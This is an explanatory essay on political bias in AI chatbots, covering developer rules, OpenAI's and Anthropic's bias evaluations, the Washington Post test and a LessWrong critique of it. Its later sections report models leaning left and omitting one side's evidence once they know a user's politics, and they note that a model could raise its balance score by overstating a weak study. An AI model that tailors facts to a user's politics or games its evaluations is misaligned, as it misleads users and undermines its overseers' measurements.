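At the low estimate, 100 workers get a raise for every job lost, and both voters support the increase. At the high estimate, only 10 workers get a raise for every job lost, so the first voter still supports the increase but the second opposes it. The second voter's break-even point is 1,000,000/40 = 25,000 lost jobs, so better evidence about employment could change her mind. It wouldn't change the first voter's, because he supports the increase across the whole credible range. This example leaves out prices and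 profits, which would also matter, but it shows that a helpful answer has to give everyone the same range of job losses, explain why the studies differ, and describe the trade-off that each voter has to make for themselves.

OpenAI's rules permit that answer. Under them, a model should give evidence on factual questions, must not change the facts to suit the user, and may give ranges for uncertain numbers. But a model that copied the example about taxing the wealthy would reply that supporters expect higher pay and opponents fear job losses, so the second voter would have no number to compare with 25,000. OpenAI also tells models to avoid expressing uncertainty in percentages unless someone asks. A phrase like "it might reduce employment" reads more naturally, but it leaves the problem of inductive risk with the developer, because the model has to choose how much certainty "might" or "would"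 requires.

Under Anthropic's rule, the question lacks both kinds of consensus, so Claude should represent multiple perspectives. It would follow the constitution best by explaining that people disagree about jobs because the evidence is ambiguous, and about the trade-off because their values differ. The executive order calls for a similar answer. Its truth-seeking principle requires a model to acknowledge that the studies conflict, and its neutrality principle bars the model from saying, unprompted, that the wage should rise. If the second voter gives her 40-to-1 weight and asks for advice, the order allows the model to make a recommendation because it would rest on a judgment she supplied.

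A good answer would therefore satisfy all these rules, but a bland one would satisfy them almost as well. The rules also don't specify who decides that 10,000 to 100,000 is the credible range. A model that drew on studies from only one group of economists could follow every rule and still mislead the second voter.

### What the developers measure

Both companies have published tests of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. In the neutral version on immigration, for example, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative version, the user claims that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't at the border.

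Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades every answer from 0 to 1, where 0 would be perfectly objective. It looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side and neglecting others
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Charged prompts caused the most bias, and charged liberal prompts caused more than charged conservative ones. These scores are from October 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced the models.

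The National Education Policy Center's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?* objects to this design because adding bias to a question changes the question. Someone who asks why the army isn't defending the border wants a different answer from someone who asks about the border's role in the economy. OpenAI wants coverage and factual grounding to stay the same across versions, but when the questions differ, a grader can't easily tell whether a difference between the answers is relevant or biased.

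Anthropic's test, described in the same November 2025 post, gives a model pairs of requests that differ only in their political side, such as arguing that the Democratic or the Republican approach to healthcare is better. A grading model then compares the two answers. If one is three detailed paragraphs and the other is only a list, the pair fails. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and it separately measures how often a model refuses to answer and how often it acknowledges opposing arguments.

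Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66. The differences among the top four are too small to mean much, especially because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the main grader. All of these models are now out of date. Anthropic says it still tests for bias before every launch.

Pairing avoids much of the problem with OpenAI's charged questions because both requests are for the same kind of work. But neither test scores factual accuracy separately from balance. OpenAI rightly notes that an answer can be biased even if every fact in it is correct, but none of its five measures would detect a false figure in a balanced answer. OpenAI also left web search out of its test, although search can determine which studies a model finds. In Anthropic's test, one essay could claim that a higher minimum wage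 would eliminate no jobs and the other that it would eliminate 500,000. The pair could pass if both essays were equally thorough and well written, even though both claims lie outside the credible range.

Scoring balance alone can penalize accuracy. If ten good studies support one side's factual claim and only one supports the other's, an accurate model would write a stronger essay for the first side, and a grader looking for equal evidence might mark it down. The model could raise its score by overstating the single study.

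### The dispute over the Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested the companies' claims. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked several models political questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of perceived slant. The models had to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

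OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time, endorsing, for instance, single-payer healthcare and electing the president by popular vote. Google's Gemini included both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43 percent of the time and both sides in the other 57 percent. Even Arya, a model that the right-wing site Gab built on what it calls conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

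OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products. Schaul asked every question five times to check for consistency, and the shares stayed fairly stable. That rules out chance variation in individual answers, but the instructions themselves could still have biased the results.

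A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, tested that possibility by removing the newspaper's conditions one after another. The table shows how often the models gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No added instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
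| No added instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

In the critique's tests, the newspaper's full instructions produced results similar to the published ones, so OpenAI's failure to replicate them is puzzling. The 30-word limit had a large effect, which makes sense because it is hard to state two positions fairly in so few words. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title may also have mattered, perhaps because essays usually argue for one side, but the difference was within the margin of error.

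The last row leaves out questions if fewer than 30 percent of Republicans favour the supposedly right-leaning answer or fewer than 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning one. One such question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans would say no, so the same answer from a model does not show a preference for Democrats. The exclusion is a fair way to measure partisanship, but it would not remove answers that are popular but factually wrong.

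Mentioning both sides is also a weak standard of balance. One reader of the critique pointed out that a model could always mention both sides and still choose the left-wing policy every time. The critique's stricter scoring supports this concern. On the questions that remained, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, though only 21.1 percent failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration. Of Claude's answers, 29.5 percent showed some preference for the left, and all gave right-leaning arguments real consideration. The scoring was done by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which are newer models from the same two companies whose models were being tested. Human checks of small samples mostly agreed with their scores.

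On this evidence, the newspaper's headline figure greatly overstates how one-sided GPT-5.5 is in ordinary use, but the model does lean left. The cause is less clear. According to the critique, facts sometimes favour the position that the newspaper scored as left-leaning. It gives tariffs as an example, since there is ample evidence that they tend to do harm. A model that reports this evidence would be scored as left-leaning for a factual statement that many Republicans once made proudly. But this can't explain why a model would endorse electing the president by popular vote, because that choice depends heavily on how one values equal votes against the influence of smaller states.

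Neither the newspaper's scores nor the critique's can separate these explanations. Hall, commenting on the results for the newspaper, described political answers as facts with values added on top, and a score for the finished answer combines the two. Another reader of the critique suggested asking about evidence and moral arguments separately, then checking whether a model follows the evidence equally well whether it favours the left or the right. This test would do more than any other idea in the dispute to show whether a model had applied the developers' rules correctly.

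### Rules, tests and behaviour in use

Published rules give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. If a model tells a supporter and an opponent of a tax different things about how much revenue the tax raises, a reader of the Spec can call this a fault, and OpenAI can't reply that it intended the difference. But OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind a new version or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it never covers every situation.

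Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec, using 596 prompts that cover 225 points in the document. GPT-4o complied with 72 percent of them, GPT-5 Thinking with 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking with 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. The test also has fewer than three prompts per point on average, so it provides little evidence about any single rule, including the one against changing facts to suit the user. The scores are more recent than those from the 2025 bias test, but they cover the whole Spec, so they can't show whether political bias has fallen since then.

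A company that runs its own test also chooses the prompts, the grader and the figures to publish. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, but it accepts that the rate is low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01 percent would still allow bias in a tenth of the political ones. OpenAI's detailed results also come from American English prompts. Outside researchers can choose their own prompts and methods. *SpecEval* (2025) is an outside attempt to measure how well models follow their developers' specifications. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish test in which Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues used a questionnaire from the 2022 general election and found that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain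 parties.

The largest omission from these tests is personalization. The newspaper switched it off, and neither company's test gives the model a profile or a long history with a user. Fu and colleagues found that information about a user's politics made models much more likely to leave out one side's evidence. A model could pass every test in this dispute and still give the two voters different information about job losses once it has data on how they vote.

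Federal agencies are well placed to find out because they can ask vendors for bias tests before buying. An agency could require a vendor to ask its model the minimum wage question on behalf of users with different politics, and to report the employment estimates separately from the advice.
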